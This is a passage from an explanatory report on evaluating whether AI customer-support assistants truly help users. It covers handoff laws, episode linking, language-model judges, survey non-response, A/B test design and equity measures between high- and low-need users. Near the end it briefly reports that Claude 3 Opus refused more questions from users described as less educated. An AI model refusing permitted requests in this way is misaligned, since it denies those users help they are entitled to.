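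The warning about rushed agents is harder to dismiss, and it should worry high-need users most. In the example, the company could meet the 15-minute limit without hiring anyone if its ten agents cut their average call from 10 minutes to about 8.3. The easiest way might be to hurry people like Tomas, as Sprint's old pay scheme encouraged its agents to do.

An April version of the bill would have exempted cases where pressure to meet strict time limits might increase fraud, unauthorized access or financial harm. The enacted law has no such exception. But it limits how long customers wait, not how long they talk, so a company with enough staff doesn't need to rush anyone.

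The legal limit of 15 minutes may also be too long, since many customers may leave before a human answers. The Assembly committee cites a 2024 paper by the polling company Ipsos, in which 88% of respondents preferred talking to a human and only 35% felt that chatbots solved their problems effectively. Those respondents had in mind chatbots much weaker than today's. The Senate committee quotes a company's survey of 594 consumers, 81% of whom would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI immediately. Only 16% of that group, or 13% of everyone surveyed, would wait 11 minutes or more. People may be more patient when a great deal is at stake, since callers who gave up on the US Social Security line typically held for 22 to 38 minutes first.

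Judging companies by outcomes would be better in principle and would avoid some of these problems. A company whose assistant solved nearly everything would not need many staff on standby, and one that quickly connected people to agents who could not help would fail. But regulators would have to define a solved problem, and vendors' definitions can count a customer who leaves without saying anything as a success. Waiting times are much easier to check. New York's ban on repeated irrelevant answers goes partway towards judging outcomes, because it concerns whether the service addresses the customer's problem.

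### Changes by vendors

PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that the vendors Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handoffs into their AI services, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. However, Fin can still charge for a resolution after a staff member has joined the conversation.

Zendesk's change makes handoffs a little cheaper for operators, but the fee is probably small compared with the cost of staff. Suppose the operator in the $40 example paid a vendor $1 for every conversation, including those that a human finished. If the vendor stopped charging for conversations that a human finished, the operator would do best to hand users over when p was below 82.5%, up from 80%. The $20 penalty from a containment target has a far larger effect.

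The change may affect Zendesk's own incentives more. Zendesk now earns nothing from a conversation that a human finishes, so it has a reason to make handoffs rarer, either by solving more problems or by keeping users with the assistant longer.

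## Finding out whether each user was helped

The containment rate does not show whether fewer handoffs mean more solved problems. To find out, an operator needs to group each user's contacts into episodes, decide what counts as solved, get the outcome of each episode, and average the results over users.

Suppose ten users contact an assistant. Nine get what they need in one chat. The tenth writes six times about the same problem, never reaches a human and never gets it solved.

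| What the operator counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts contained | 15 ÷ 15 | 100% |
| Contacts that solved a problem | 9 ÷ 15 | 60% |
| Users helped | 9 ÷ 10 | 90% |

Containment does not reflect the failure at all. The share of contacts that solved a problem overstates it, because the tenth user is counted six times. If the sixth chat had worked, that share would still be 67%, even though everyone would have been helped. Counting users gives the share of people helped but not how hard they had to try, so the operator has to measure that separately.

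### Joining contacts into episodes

Two contacts belong to one episode if they come from the same person and concern the same problem. The person is easy to identify if they use a bank's app, but much harder to identify if they chat without logging in and then phone. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) analysed a month of chats and calls at a consumer-goods company. Only 983 of the 8,880 sessions were linked to a case record.

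Even companies with excellent data find it difficult to identify the problem a user is trying to solve. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) wanted to know how many searches people needed per task on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They had no good way to identify tasks, so they used sessions, which ended after 30 minutes without activity. The paper also describes a bug that gave people very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more adverts. An operator could similarly mistake a rising number of chats for a sign that its assistant is popular, when users may be coming back because it didn't help them.

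A support desk can label each contact by subject and link contacts from the same person on the same subject within a set period. A 30-day period would link Tomas's two chats, but a seven-day period would not. The label should be based on the whole chat, since his second one opens with a declined card. It should also be specific, because the label "billing" would link a new double charge in April to the one from March, while "second charge for March" would not. Staff can check the rule by reading a few hundred pairs of contacts and judging which belong together.

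### Deciding what counts as solved

The operator should decide what counts as help for each kind of problem before it sees any results. For a double charge, the obvious test is whether the refund reached the customer's account. A promise of a refund is not enough. For a question about how something works, the user needs a correct answer that they can follow. When users ask for things they are not entitled to, the best an assistant can do is refuse clearly and explain how to appeal, so those cases are better kept in a separate category.

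It makes no difference to Tomas whether the assistant or a human issues his refund, so a case that staff solve after a handoff should count as solved. The operator can record separately who solved it.

Some users will have several problems during the period. If user i has kᵢ episodes and sᵢ of them end in a solution, then for N users

share of help per user = (1/N) × Σ(sᵢ/kᵢ).

If the desk solves all five of one user's problems and fails to solve another user's only problem, it has solved 83% of problems. That figure describes the desk's work, but the average success rate across users, which gives each person equal weight, is 50%.

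### Sources of outcome data

| Source | What the operator learns | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Account records | Whether the refund was paid or the card arrived | Many questions leave no record, and a refund may be for the wrong charge |
| Later contacts on any channel | Whether the user came back with the same problem | Users who gave up look the same as users who got help |
| A follow-up question some days later | Whether the user thinks the problem is solved | Most people do not answer, and some misremember |
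| A language model reading the transcript | Whether the conversation looks successful | The model cannot see what happened afterwards |

Account records are the best source where they exist, because they cover everyone, including people who would never answer a survey. They would show that Tomas's first chat did not get him a refund. Records of later contacts are almost as easy to collect, but they have to include phone calls and emails.

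Answers to follow-up questions depend heavily on when users are asked. Right after his first chat, Tomas might sincerely have said that his problem was solved, because the assistant had told him that the charge would disappear. After his next bill, he would have known that it wasn't solved. Nobody seems to have published a test of delayed questions with an AI support assistant, so it is unclear how much the delay would change the figures.

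### Language models as judges

Operators like to have a language model grade transcripts because it can read all of them. They usually check the model's grades against those of people who also read only the transcripts, as Gupta and colleagues did with Nubank's analysts. The customers might have disagreed with both the model and the analysts.

Hong and Potteiger compared a model's estimates of customer satisfaction with customers' own ratings. GPT-4.1 read each transcript and estimated how satisfied the customer was, from 1 to 5. In 385 chats that customers had rated, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean that they put the chats in the same order. Excluding chats where the scores differed by two points or more would raise the correlation to 0.914, but an operator cannot identify those chats without the customers' ratings.

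The researchers then read the 83 chats with these large differences. The model had scored 39 of them too high. In 23 of those, the assistant was fluent and courteous but left the task unfinished. One customer asked where to buy a product and kept getting general guidance. The model gave that chat a 4, while the customer gave it a 1.

The model had scored the other 44 too low. In 29 of these, the problem was still unsolved but the customer liked how the assistant had dealt with it. One customer, whose delivery was missing a large bag, gave a 5 after the assistant took down the details, while the model gave a 2. The 2 is arguably the better measure of help, because the bag was still missing. A customer's rating is therefore a poor substitute for asking whether the problem is solved. Hong and Potteiger published the study through Dimension Labs, whose software produced the scores. They have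 not yet tested whether a revised prompt would do better.

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested how well apparent satisfaction tracks success. They had assistants serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, which let them check each result mainly against the company's database. Three people independently rated 150 of the conversations. Language models rated a larger set, in which fewer tasks had failed.

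| Judge | Failures among conversations it approved | Failures among all conversations it judged |
|---|---|---|
| Three people rating satisfaction | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Model that saw only the dialogue | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Model that also saw the customer's goal and the tool calls | 20.0% | 40.2% |

The human ratings were essentially no guide to whether the task had succeeded. One conversation that stopped partway through achieved nothing, yet people rated it 4.6 out of 7, the highest human rating for any version the researchers had deliberately weakened. This is worrying for an operator that limits turns, because a chat that ends early can still read pleasantly.

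Showing the model the goal and the tool calls helped a great deal, but a fifth of the conversations it approved had still failed. When two assistants' true success rates were at least 10 points apart, the model rated the worse one higher less than 1% of the time, but when the gap was smaller, it did so 31% of the time. An operator choosing between two versions of its own assistant will often face a gap that small.

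Studies outside customer support also give reasons for caution about relying on models or outside readers to judge whether a user was helped. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) asked four models to predict which outputs of a personalised research tool its users had disliked. The models did no better than a judge that always gave the most common answer. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), GPT-4o-mini labelled chatbot conversations as completed, partly completed or not completed. One researcher agreed with its labels 52% of the time and another 39%, but the two agreed with each other only 62% of the time, partly because some users had just said "Hi" and had no task to complete. When *Online vs Offline* (2024) compared outside readers with the people who had talked to four chatbots, the readers barely agreed with one another and missed differences that the users had reported.

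Stronger models will probably read transcripts better than these did, but Tomas's next bill will still not be in the transcript.

An imperfect judge can still be useful if the operator knows its error rates. Suppose account records give the true outcome for a random sample of episodes, and that the judge passes a share a of the solved ones and a share b of the unsolved ones. If it passes a share m of all episodes, the true share solved is

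h = (m − b) ÷ (a − b).

If 74% of cases are solved, and a judge passes 95% of the solved cases (a) and 40% of the unsolved ones (b), its overall pass rate will be 80.7%. The formula corrects this to 74%, but the correction is only as good as the estimates of a and b. If the judge passes unsolved chats with confused users more often than other unsolved chats, the operator needs a separate estimate of b for them.

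### Allowing for people who do not answer

Surveys of support customers often get very few replies. At the company that Hong and Potteiger studied, customers rated 537 of 8,880 sessions, or 6%. GPT-4.1 gave those sessions an average score of 3.62 and the unrated ones 2.91, which suggests that people who had a worse experience were less likely to leave a rating. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the researchers could check the model's scores only on sessions that customers had rated.

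The usual correction weights each reply by the inverse of the person's chance of replying. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) traces the method to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. If one in five people like Irene replies, each of their replies counts for five people, and if one in 20 people like Tomas replies, each of theirs counts for 20.

The table applies this to the 100-user example with confused users cut short, scaled up to 10,000 users to avoid fractions of a person.

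| | Plain users | Confused users |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Problems solved | 7,200 | 200 |
| Share who reply | 20% | 5% |
| Replies | 1,600 | 100 |
| Replies that report a solution | 1,440 | 10 |
| Weight of each reply | 5 | 20 |

The raw survey shows 1,450 solutions in 1,700 replies, or 85%. The weighted figure is

(1,440 × 5 + 10 × 20) ÷ (1,600 × 5 + 100 × 20) = 7,400 ÷ 10,000 = 74%,

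which is the true rate. To calculate the weights, the operator has to estimate everyone's chance of replying from things it knows about all users, such as how many messages they wrote and whether they had been in touch before.

The method works only if, among users who look alike in those respects, the chance of replying does not depend on whether the problem was solved. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Suppose instead that 20% of the confused users who got a solution reply, but only 3.3% of those who did not get one. The overall reply rate for confused users is still 5%, so the operator sees nothing unusual. But 40 of their 100 replies now report a solution, and the weighted figure is 80% instead of 74%. *On the impact of nonresponse in logistic regression* points out that nobody can verify the assumption without collecting data on the people who did not respond.

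*Inverse probability weighting and doubly robust methods* (Härkänen, Kaikkonen and colleagues, 2014) describes a Finnish health survey sent to 31,000 people. The researchers used official registers to look up everyone, including those who never replied. The registers showed that 29.6% of men were entitled to special reimbursement for medicine for a chronic disease. Before correction for non-response, the survey estimate was 38.3%. Weighting by traits such as age, education and marital status cut the typical error for this measure, across areas and both sexes, from 4.36 percentage points to 1.19. The researchers warn that weighting by these traits cannot correct for people who don't respond because of their health. A support desk would have a similar problem with people who ignore its survey because they have given up on the company.

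Everyone must also have some chance of replying. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) notes that most surveys include a few people who will practically never respond, and no weighting of other people's answers is certain to make up for theirs. Large weights also make the result less stable, as discussed in *balance* (2023), which describes software for such corrections. With 1,000 users in the example, only about ten confused users would reply, and changing one of their answers would move the overall figure by 2 points.

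Reminders can help with non-response that depends on whether the user was helped. If people who answer only after a second request report fewer solved problems than those who answered the first, those who never answer probably had fewer still. *A stableness of resistance model for nonresponse adjustment with callback data* (2021) turns this idea into a formal correction, which assumes that the outcome has the same effect on people's willingness to reply at each attempt. A simpler option is to choose 100 users at random from those who haven't replied and keep trying to reach them by phone.

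### What the user had to spend

Once Tomas has his refund, he and Irene both count as helped, although she wrote one sentence and he needed two chats over two weeks. For the whole episode, the operator can add up the user's time, including waiting, and count the attempts and the times the user had to repeat something.

Averages can also hide the time and effort some users spend. Suppose the nine users who got help in one chat spent 4 minutes each, and the tenth spent 10 minutes on each of six chats. Average handle time is 6.4 minutes and the median user spent 4, but the tenth user spent an hour. Reporting the share of users who spent over half an hour or needed more than two attempts would be more informative. Unsolved episodes should be reported separately, because someone who gives up after one message has spent very little time.

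Many companies ask about effort in a survey instead. The customer effort score comes from a 2010 article by Dixon, Freeman and Toman. According to Call Centre Helper's *Debunking the Customer Effort Score*, they found that it predicted loyalty better than satisfaction or the Net Promoter Score. But a passage quoted by CustomerThink shows that they measured loyalty by what customers intended to do.

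In 2015 de Haan, Verhoef and Wiesel studied whether customers stayed with a firm. MeasuringU reports that they had data from 6,649 Dutch customers of 93 firms. The correlation with staying for two years was 0.184 for satisfaction, 0.170 for the Net Promoter Score and −0.073 for the effort score. All three correlations are weak, and the effort score's is the weakest. Even a correlation of 0.184 accounts for only about 3% of the variation.

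This is a good reason not to use the effort score to forecast sales, but it shows little about whether effort matters to users. They lose the time whether or not they later switch companies, and people who depend on a public agency often cannot switch. A language model's guess is also a poor replacement for the survey. In Hong and Potteiger's study, the model's estimate of effort had a correlation of only −0.26 with customers' ratings of how easy the contact was, where −1 would have been perfect agreement. Minutes spent and attempts made are easier to count reliably.

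### Assigning users to versions

To find out which of two versions of an assistant helps more people, an operator should assign each user to one version for the whole test. If it assigns each conversation separately, a user seeking a refund may get version A in their first chat and version B in their second. Whether or not they get the refund, the operator can't attribute the result to one version alone.

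Suppose 1,000 users start with each version. Version A leaves 300 people who come back with the same problem, and version B leaves 100.

| Contacts handled | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Each user keeps one version | 1,300 | 1,100 |
| Each conversation is assigned afresh | 1,200 | 1,200 |

In the second row, the count no longer includes the extra work that version A creates. Version B also handles 150 of the people A failed, which will probably lower B's scores. An analyst could trace each return to the version that handled the first chat, but still wouldn't know how Tomas would have done with the same version throughout.

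*Designing Multi-Arm Experiments for Global Average Treatment Effects Under Partial Interference* (2021) compares two designs for Facebook's tests of video playback settings. One gave each user a single setting, and the other could give the same user different settings for different videos. The second design had much smaller margins of error, but its estimates differed systematically from the first's. It made settings that used a lot of data look even better at preventing stalls, and settings that used little look even worse. An operator that tests its assistant with the second design could likewise get a precise but wrong answer.

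Vendors' testing tools differ in whether they assign versions by user or by session. Voiceflow keeps each user on the same version across sessions. Google Cloud's *Traffic splitting (A/B testing)* describes a tool that randomises sessions, and for another of its experiment tools Google Cloud lists results that count sessions and turns, such as handoffs and abandoned calls. ElevenLabs writes in *Experiments* that its routing depends on the conversation's ID, but also that the same user always reaches the same version. Both can be true only if a user's conversations share an ID or the software links them otherwise, so an operator would need to check.

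The vendor FeatBit takes the opposite view in *Should AI Experiments Randomize by User or Conversation?*, which considers assignment by conversation usually clearer for decisions about how to handle support cases. Assignment by conversation is also easier when users are anonymous, and it yields more units to compare. It may be good enough for testing a greeting. But it suits a test of lasting help only if every chat in a case gets the same version, and the software would have to link Tomas's second chat to the old case before he had explained what it was about.

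One drawback of assignment by user is that Tomas stays with a version that has already failed him. The harm would be smaller if both versions offered a human to anyone who returned with the same problem. The operator should also assign by account number where it can. Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker (2010) explain that most online tests identify users by a cookie, a small file in the browser, and a cookie cannot link a person's chat to their phone call. People who share an account may need to share a version too. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) gives the example of business contracts, under which all users must have the same features.

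### The privacy cost of linking contacts

A record of every time Tomas asked for help, on every channel, reveals more about him than any one chat. It could show that he has trouble with money, or that he finds explanations harder to follow than he did a year ago. A company could also use it against him, because such records would identify the most expensive users as well as those who need better help. Sprint ended the contracts of customers who called too often.

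Gupta and colleagues describe some of the usual privacy protections at Nubank, which removes or masks names and other direct identifiers in its evaluation datasets and redacts sensitive financial details. It limits who can see conversation logs and for how long, and it records access. Its contracts forbid outside model providers from training on its data. These measures reduce the risk but do not remove it, because linking a person's contacts requires a code that stays the same each time they get in touch, and anyone who can match that code to a name can read the whole history.

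The operator can reduce the risk further by keeping less data. To tell whether Tomas was helped, it needs only the dates of his contacts, the problem and the outcome, and it can delete the text after extracting these. It can also tell people about the linking, as the Finnish researchers told their participants about the registers. It doesn't have to link everyone, because a random sample of 2,000 users with known outcomes would be enough to estimate the overall share of users helped, to within about 2 percentage points, even at a company with millions of customers.

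## Comparing help between users with different needs

An operator that knows what share of its users got help still has to find out whether Tomas was as likely to get it as Irene. It also has to decide how large a difference in likelihood is acceptable, given that his case takes longer.

### Equal effort, effort by need or equal results

Fair treatment could mean spending the same effort on every user, spending more on those who need more, or giving everyone the same chance of a solution. In the 100-user example, the desk solves 10% of confused cases if it spends 3 minutes on each and 70% if it spends 15. Suppose each further minute adds 5 percentage points, the average gain between 3 and 15 minutes.

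| Standard | Minutes per plain user | Minutes per confused user | Plain cases solved | Confused cases solved | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effort | 4 | 4 | 90% | 15% | 400 |
| More effort for greater need | 4 | 15 | 90% | 70% | 620 |
| Equal results | 4 | 19 | 90% | 90% | 700 |

Equal results would probably take more time than the table suggests, because the last few minutes of help usually achieve less than the first few. They would be impossible if some users have problems that no one can help with.

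Health economists have studied the same conflict for decades. In *Efficiency, Equity and Equality in Health and Health Care*, Culyer (2015) distinguishes horizontal equity, which means treating people alike if they are alike in relevant respects, from vertical equity, which means treating people differently in proportion to their relevant differences. Achieving equal health requires spending more on some people than on others, but spending according to need typically still leaves people with unequal health, as does spending the same amount on each person.

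Need is also hard to define. Tomas needs more than Irene if need means the minutes a case requires, but Irene needs more if it means how much a person could gain from the desk's effort, because her chance of a solution can rise from zero to 90% and his only to 70%. Culyer and Wagstaff (1992), in *Need, equity and equality in health and health care*, show that allocating health spending by either need or capacity to benefit creates anomalies and inequity. Of the principles they compare, only equality of health avoids this.

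But an operator can also equalise results by helping plain users less. If the desk solved 70% of each group's problems, it would solve 16 fewer plain cases than at full effort, without solving any more of the confused ones.

A standard of equal access can also fail people like Tomas. The Office of Health Economics (2001) notes that inequalities in health may widen even when people with equal need have equal access, for example because well-informed and educated people may be better at using the system. Similarly, making a human available to everyone on request does little for users who may not think to ask.

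These standards do not always conflict with efficiency. Culyer points out that an inefficient service can become more efficient without becoming less fair. The good clarifying question imagined earlier would cut the desk's total from 620 minutes to 380 without leaving anyone worse off. An operator should look for improvements like this before giving one group less help so that another can have more.

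Equal results seem the right aim when the company owes a refund, because Tomas's claim is as good as Irene's. Giving extra effort only up to some limit is easier to defend when the answer to a question matters little to the user.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and insurers, compares customers by their outcomes. Its *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances* says that vulnerable customers continue to report poor outcomes compared with others, particularly if they are vulnerable in several ways. According to Mondaq's *Delivering good outcomes for vulnerable customers*, 44% of vulnerable customers reported negative experiences with financial firms, compared with 33% of others. These figures cover all kinds of service, not just AI assistants, so they illustrate the comparison but don't show what assistants contribute to the gap.

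### Estimating need before the assistant replies

To compare groups, the operator has to sort users by need using information that doesn't depend on how the assistant treated them. Suppose the operator counts anyone whose chat lasts over ten minutes as a high-need user, and 20 users qualify when the assistant makes a full effort. If the assistant instead cuts confused users off after three minutes, none of them qualify, and the people it neglected look like quick, easy cases. Message counts, handoffs and the assistant's own confidence have the same flaw.

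Evidence of a user's need is safer if it comes from before the assistant's first reply. The user's first message shows how many subjects they raise and whether they make a clear request. The type of problem matters too, since a disputed charge usually takes longer to sort out than a change of address. The operator can also check how often the user has been in touch before.

Each of these clues can mislead. Tomas opens with a declined card, which looks like an easy question, so his earlier chat is a better sign of high need than his first message. But he came back only because the assistant failed him the first time. If the operator keeps updating its count of earlier contacts, an assistant that fails more people will cause more users to be classed as "high-need". Counting only contacts from before the comparison starts is better, though it will still miss people who gave up after one attempt.

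One way to combine the clues is to give a random sample of cases to human staff with no time limit, record how long each case takes, and train a model to predict that time from what was known before the chat. The assistant's behavior then has little effect on the estimate.

An inaccurate estimate of which users are confused makes their neglect look milder than it is. For example, if a help desk cuts only confused users short, and the estimate finds just 10 of the 20 confused users and wrongly adds 10 others, the average help measured for the group will be higher than what confused users received.

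| | True groups | Estimated groups |
|---|---|---|
| High-need cases solved | 10% | 50% |
| Other cases solved | 90% | 80% |
| Gap (points) | 80 | 30 |

The operator would see less than half of the gap, although the assistant had treated everyone exactly as before.

A badly chosen benchmark can hide the gap completely. Need adjustment compares the help users received after allowing for how hard their cases were. For each group,

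shortfall = solution rate expected for cases this hard − actual solution rate.

If the operator bases its expectation on the assistant's past results, and the assistant has always cut confused users short, the operator will expect it to solve 10% of their cases and will find no shortfall. If the operator bases its expectation on full effort, it will expect 70% and find a shortfall of 60 points. An operator that adjusts its targets for difficulty, as the job-training programmes described earlier did, should therefore base its benchmark on the best help available, such as help from staff who are under no pressure to hurry.

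Health economists' method of adjusting for need works better for comparing effort than for comparing results. *COVID-19 and Unmet Healthcare Needs of Older People* describes subtracting the part of an inequality that need explains, because need is a legitimate reason for people to use different amounts of care. *Socioeconomic-related health inequality in South Africa* uses a regression to make a similar adjustment for age and sex. Under this approach, confusion can justify spending 15 minutes on Tomas and 4 on Irene. But if the operator applied the same method to solved cases, confusion would explain the entire 80-point gap, and the adjusted gap would be zero.

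### Three ways to summarise who gets help

Let hᵢ be user i's chance of getting help. The simplest summary is the mean of hᵢ over all users. Another is the mean of hᵢ within the worst-served group.

Health economists often use a third measure, the concentration index, which shows whether something good or bad falls mainly on people at one end of a ranking. *Assessing equity of healthcare utilization in rural China* uses it to test whether richer people get more care than poorer people with the same needs. The formula is

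C = 2cov(h, r) ÷ mean(h),

where r is a person's rank from 0 to 1 and cov is the covariance, which is negative if h tends to fall as r rises. To study help, an operator can rank users from least to most need. A negative C then means that help goes disproportionately to users who need less of it.

WHO's *Annex 17. Applying summary measures of health inequality to individual data* calculates a rank by adding up the population shares up to and including a person's own, then subtracting half of that person's share. Applied to the two groups in the example, this gives plain users a rank of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and confused users a rank of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The average rank is 0.5. At full effort,

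cov(h, r) = (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9) − 0.86 × 0.5 = −0.016,

so C = 2 × (−0.016) ÷ 0.86, or about −0.04. When the desk cuts confused users short, the covariance is −0.064 and C is about −0.17.

The table adds a desk that solves 70% of everyone's problems.

| | Full effort | Confused users cut short | 70% for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Worst group's rate | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
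| Concentration index | −0.04 | −0.17 | 0 |

The mean falls when the desk neglects confused users, but it does not show which users got less help. A desk that solved 74% of every group's problems would have the same mean as the one that cuts confused users short.

The worst group's rate leaves out the results for every other group. It is 0.70 in both the first and last columns, even though the last desk solves 16 fewer cases. It is also sensitive to chance. Suppose an operator has ten groups of 100 users and solves 70% of cases in each over the long run. In any one period, the lowest of the ten rates will typically be about 63%, so the operator might spend money on a problem that does not exist.

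The concentration index gives its best possible score to the desk in the last column, which helps the fewest people. It can also miss severe neglect of a small group. With two groups, it simplifies to

C = −s(1 − s)(a − b) ÷ mean(h),

where s is the share of confused users, and a and b are the solution rates for plain and confused users. If only 2% of users were confused and the desk solved 10% of their cases, the index would be about −0.02. That looks better than the −0.04 for full effort in the original example.

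When each case is either solved or not, the index also depends on which of the two the operator counts. Counting unsolved cases gives 0.23 for full effort and 0.49 for cutting confused users short, so inequality roughly doubles. It more than quadruples if the operator counts solved cases. *Income inequality in uptake of voluntary versus organised breast cancer screening* describes the "mirror property" that the index lacks, which requires both counts to give inequality of the same size with opposite signs. *Decomposing Income-Related Inequalities in Self-Reported Depression and Self-Rated Health Among Married Immigrants* uses a correction by Erreygers that solves this. For yes-or-no outcomes, the correction multiplies the index by four times the mean, which gives −0.13 for full effort and −0.51 for cutting confused users short.

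With only two groups, publishing both groups' solution rates without the index is clearer. The index is more useful when the operator has estimated need on a scale with many levels, since it avoids an arbitrary line between high-need users and everyone else.

### When badly served users leave

All three measures can improve because the people an assistant fails stop using it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this with groups of users who decide after each round whether to stay. Let λₖ be the number of users in group k, Rₖ their average loss (a measure of how badly the system serves them), ν(Rₖ) the share who stay, and bₖ the number of newcomers. Then

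λₖ in the next round = λₖ × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ.

Suppose everyone in the 100-user example who gets no help leaves, and nobody new arrives.

| In the next round | Full effort | Confused users cut short |
|---|---|---|
| Plain users remaining | 72 | 72 |
| Confused users remaining | 14 | 2 |
| Mean chance of help | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The desk that neglected confused users now has the better average because it has hardly any of them left. But if 80 plain and 20 confused newcomers arrive every round, the averages eventually settle at about 0.885 for the desk that gives everyone full effort and 0.878 for the desk that cuts confused users short. The original 12-point difference shrinks to less than one point, although a confused newcomer still has a 70% chance of help from the first desk and a 10% chance from the second.

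Retraining can make this worse. Developers normally train a model to minimise its average loss over the users in its data. As a badly served group shrinks, it counts for less in that average, so the next version may serve it even worse and drive more of its members away. Hashimoto and colleagues show that this can happen even to groups that start out equal. In their simulation, a simple classifier was at first about equally accurate for two groups of the same size. Small random differences then grew, and in most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

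Their remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, trains for the worst-served users without needing to know which group anyone belongs to. It minimises the loss under the worst reweighting of the users in the data, within a set distance from the original data. Protecting a smaller group requires allowing more extreme reweighting. For a group that makes up a share α of users, the permitted distance is (1/α − 1)², which is 16 for a fifth of users and 81 for a tenth.

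In practice, training minimises the average of

(loss − η)² for users whose loss is above a threshold η, and zero for everyone else.

Suppose each user's loss is their chance of not getting help, and η is 0.2. Plain users have a loss of 0.1, which is below η, so they add nothing to the score. Confused users make up 0.2 of all users, so the score is 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.002 at full effort and 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.098 when the desk cuts them short. The second score is 49 times the first, while the average loss only rises from 0.14 to 0.26.

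This advantage disappears if the training data record only whether each case was solved. Every unsolved case then has a loss of 1, whoever the user is, so the score is the number of unsolved cases multiplied by a constant. Hashimoto and colleagues also note that the method's guarantee can be loose for losses of this kind. An operator would need a finer measure, such as an estimate of each user's chance of being helped.

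Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on people. They trained autocomplete systems on tweets, some mostly in Standard American English and others mostly in African American English. Online workers then copied tweets in one of the two dialects, rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. From 1,000 workers' answers, the researchers simulated how each group would grow or shrink. The new method raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%, with only a slight loss for the majority. But the workers did not leave or return in reality, and the systems were far simpler than a support assistant.

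Putting the worst-off first has drawbacks. The approach follows the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for making the worst-off group as well off as possible, and Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits the objections to his theory, such as its extreme aversion to risk. It can also give bad data the priority meant for a neglected minority. On a support desk, people demanding refunds they are not owed would have a high loss in every round, and training might push the assistant strongly toward pleasing them unless the operator left those cases out.

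*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that decisions that look fair at each step can make a group's under-representation worse over time as users leave. Equalising a factor between groups keeps their shares of users stable only if that factor is what drives people away. If Tomas leaves because he has no refund, giving him as many turns as Irene will not keep him. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) also aims for fairness without group labels, by changing how much weight different examples get in training.

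An operator can prevent users who leave from distorting its figures without a new training method. It can list everyone who contacted it in January, follow them all for six months, and include in the total those who leave. The desk that ends conversations with confused users early then has a rate of 74%, however many of them have left.

### Giving the same task to different users

The assistant has already failed users in that January group by the time they leave. Tests before release can find some gaps earlier, and the most direct method is to keep the task the same and vary who asks.

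*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares how well computer-use agents, which carry out tasks by operating a web browser, help different kinds of users. Its 74 tasks include booking a stay and comparing products. A language model played 44 invented users from four groups: experts, older people, young people and busy practical users. It rewrote each task in the user's own words and answered the agent's questions. The agent saw only this conversation. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, attempted every task as the agent.

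| Who asked | Average share of the task completed |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | 68.9% |
| Experts | 50.4% |
| Practical users | 44.5% |
| Young people | 41.4% |
| Older people | 40.2% |

Part of the drop from the original instruction is misleading. In 11.2% of the cases that lost points, the automatic check marked the agent down for stopping for a review or leaving the last step to the user, as the user had asked. These requests were most common among experts, so the true gap between experts and older people may be wider than 10 points. Older people also left more requirements unsaid, which explained 22.9% of their losses, compared with 6.2% for experts. But across all users, the most common cause of lost points was that the agent acted on what the user had said and got it wrong.

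A test like this can change which model an operator should choose. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.4% on the original instructions, among the best of the nine models, but only 36.0% on older people's requests, where it came seventh.

Telling the agent about the user did not close the gap. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra each user's profile, it wrote shorter answers for older people and completed 7 percentage points less of their information tasks (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 11.5). Requiring it to ask at least one question before acting did not help either. Agents in the main experiment had asked 609 questions, but only 24% of those questions were about something the user had left out.

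The older users in this test also had less schooling and lower incomes than the experts, so the results cannot show which of these differences mattered. The users were invented, and Li and colleagues warn against generalizing the gaps to real populations. The test does show that current models can do the same task much better or worse depending on how someone asks for it.

### Judging an answer by who receives it

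The same answer can help one user but not another. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to create a moderate calorie deficit may suit a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

One study collected advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another model rate the advice's safety from 1 to 7. The answers scored about 5, which counts as safe, when the judge had no information about the user. When the judge read the profile of a highly vulnerable user, the same answers scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe. Scores stayed the same or rose slightly when the profile described a user with low vulnerability.

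Real users may reveal some of their circumstances, so Kempermann and colleagues included as many as five facts about the user in the question and collected new answers. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, but remained about a point below the scores from a judge given no information about the user. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because the researchers did not check the judge's ratings against those of human experts.

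A judge of a support assistant's answers should therefore know what is at stake for the user. "Wait for your next bill" is tolerable advice about a $45 error if the customer has savings, but could cause a missed rent payment if they don't. Giving the user's profile to the assistant is riskier than giving it to the judge. It made GPT-6 Astra's answers to older people worse, and Claude 3 Opus refused more questions from users whose biographies described them as less educated. An operator can show the judge the profile and test separately whether the assistant should see it too.

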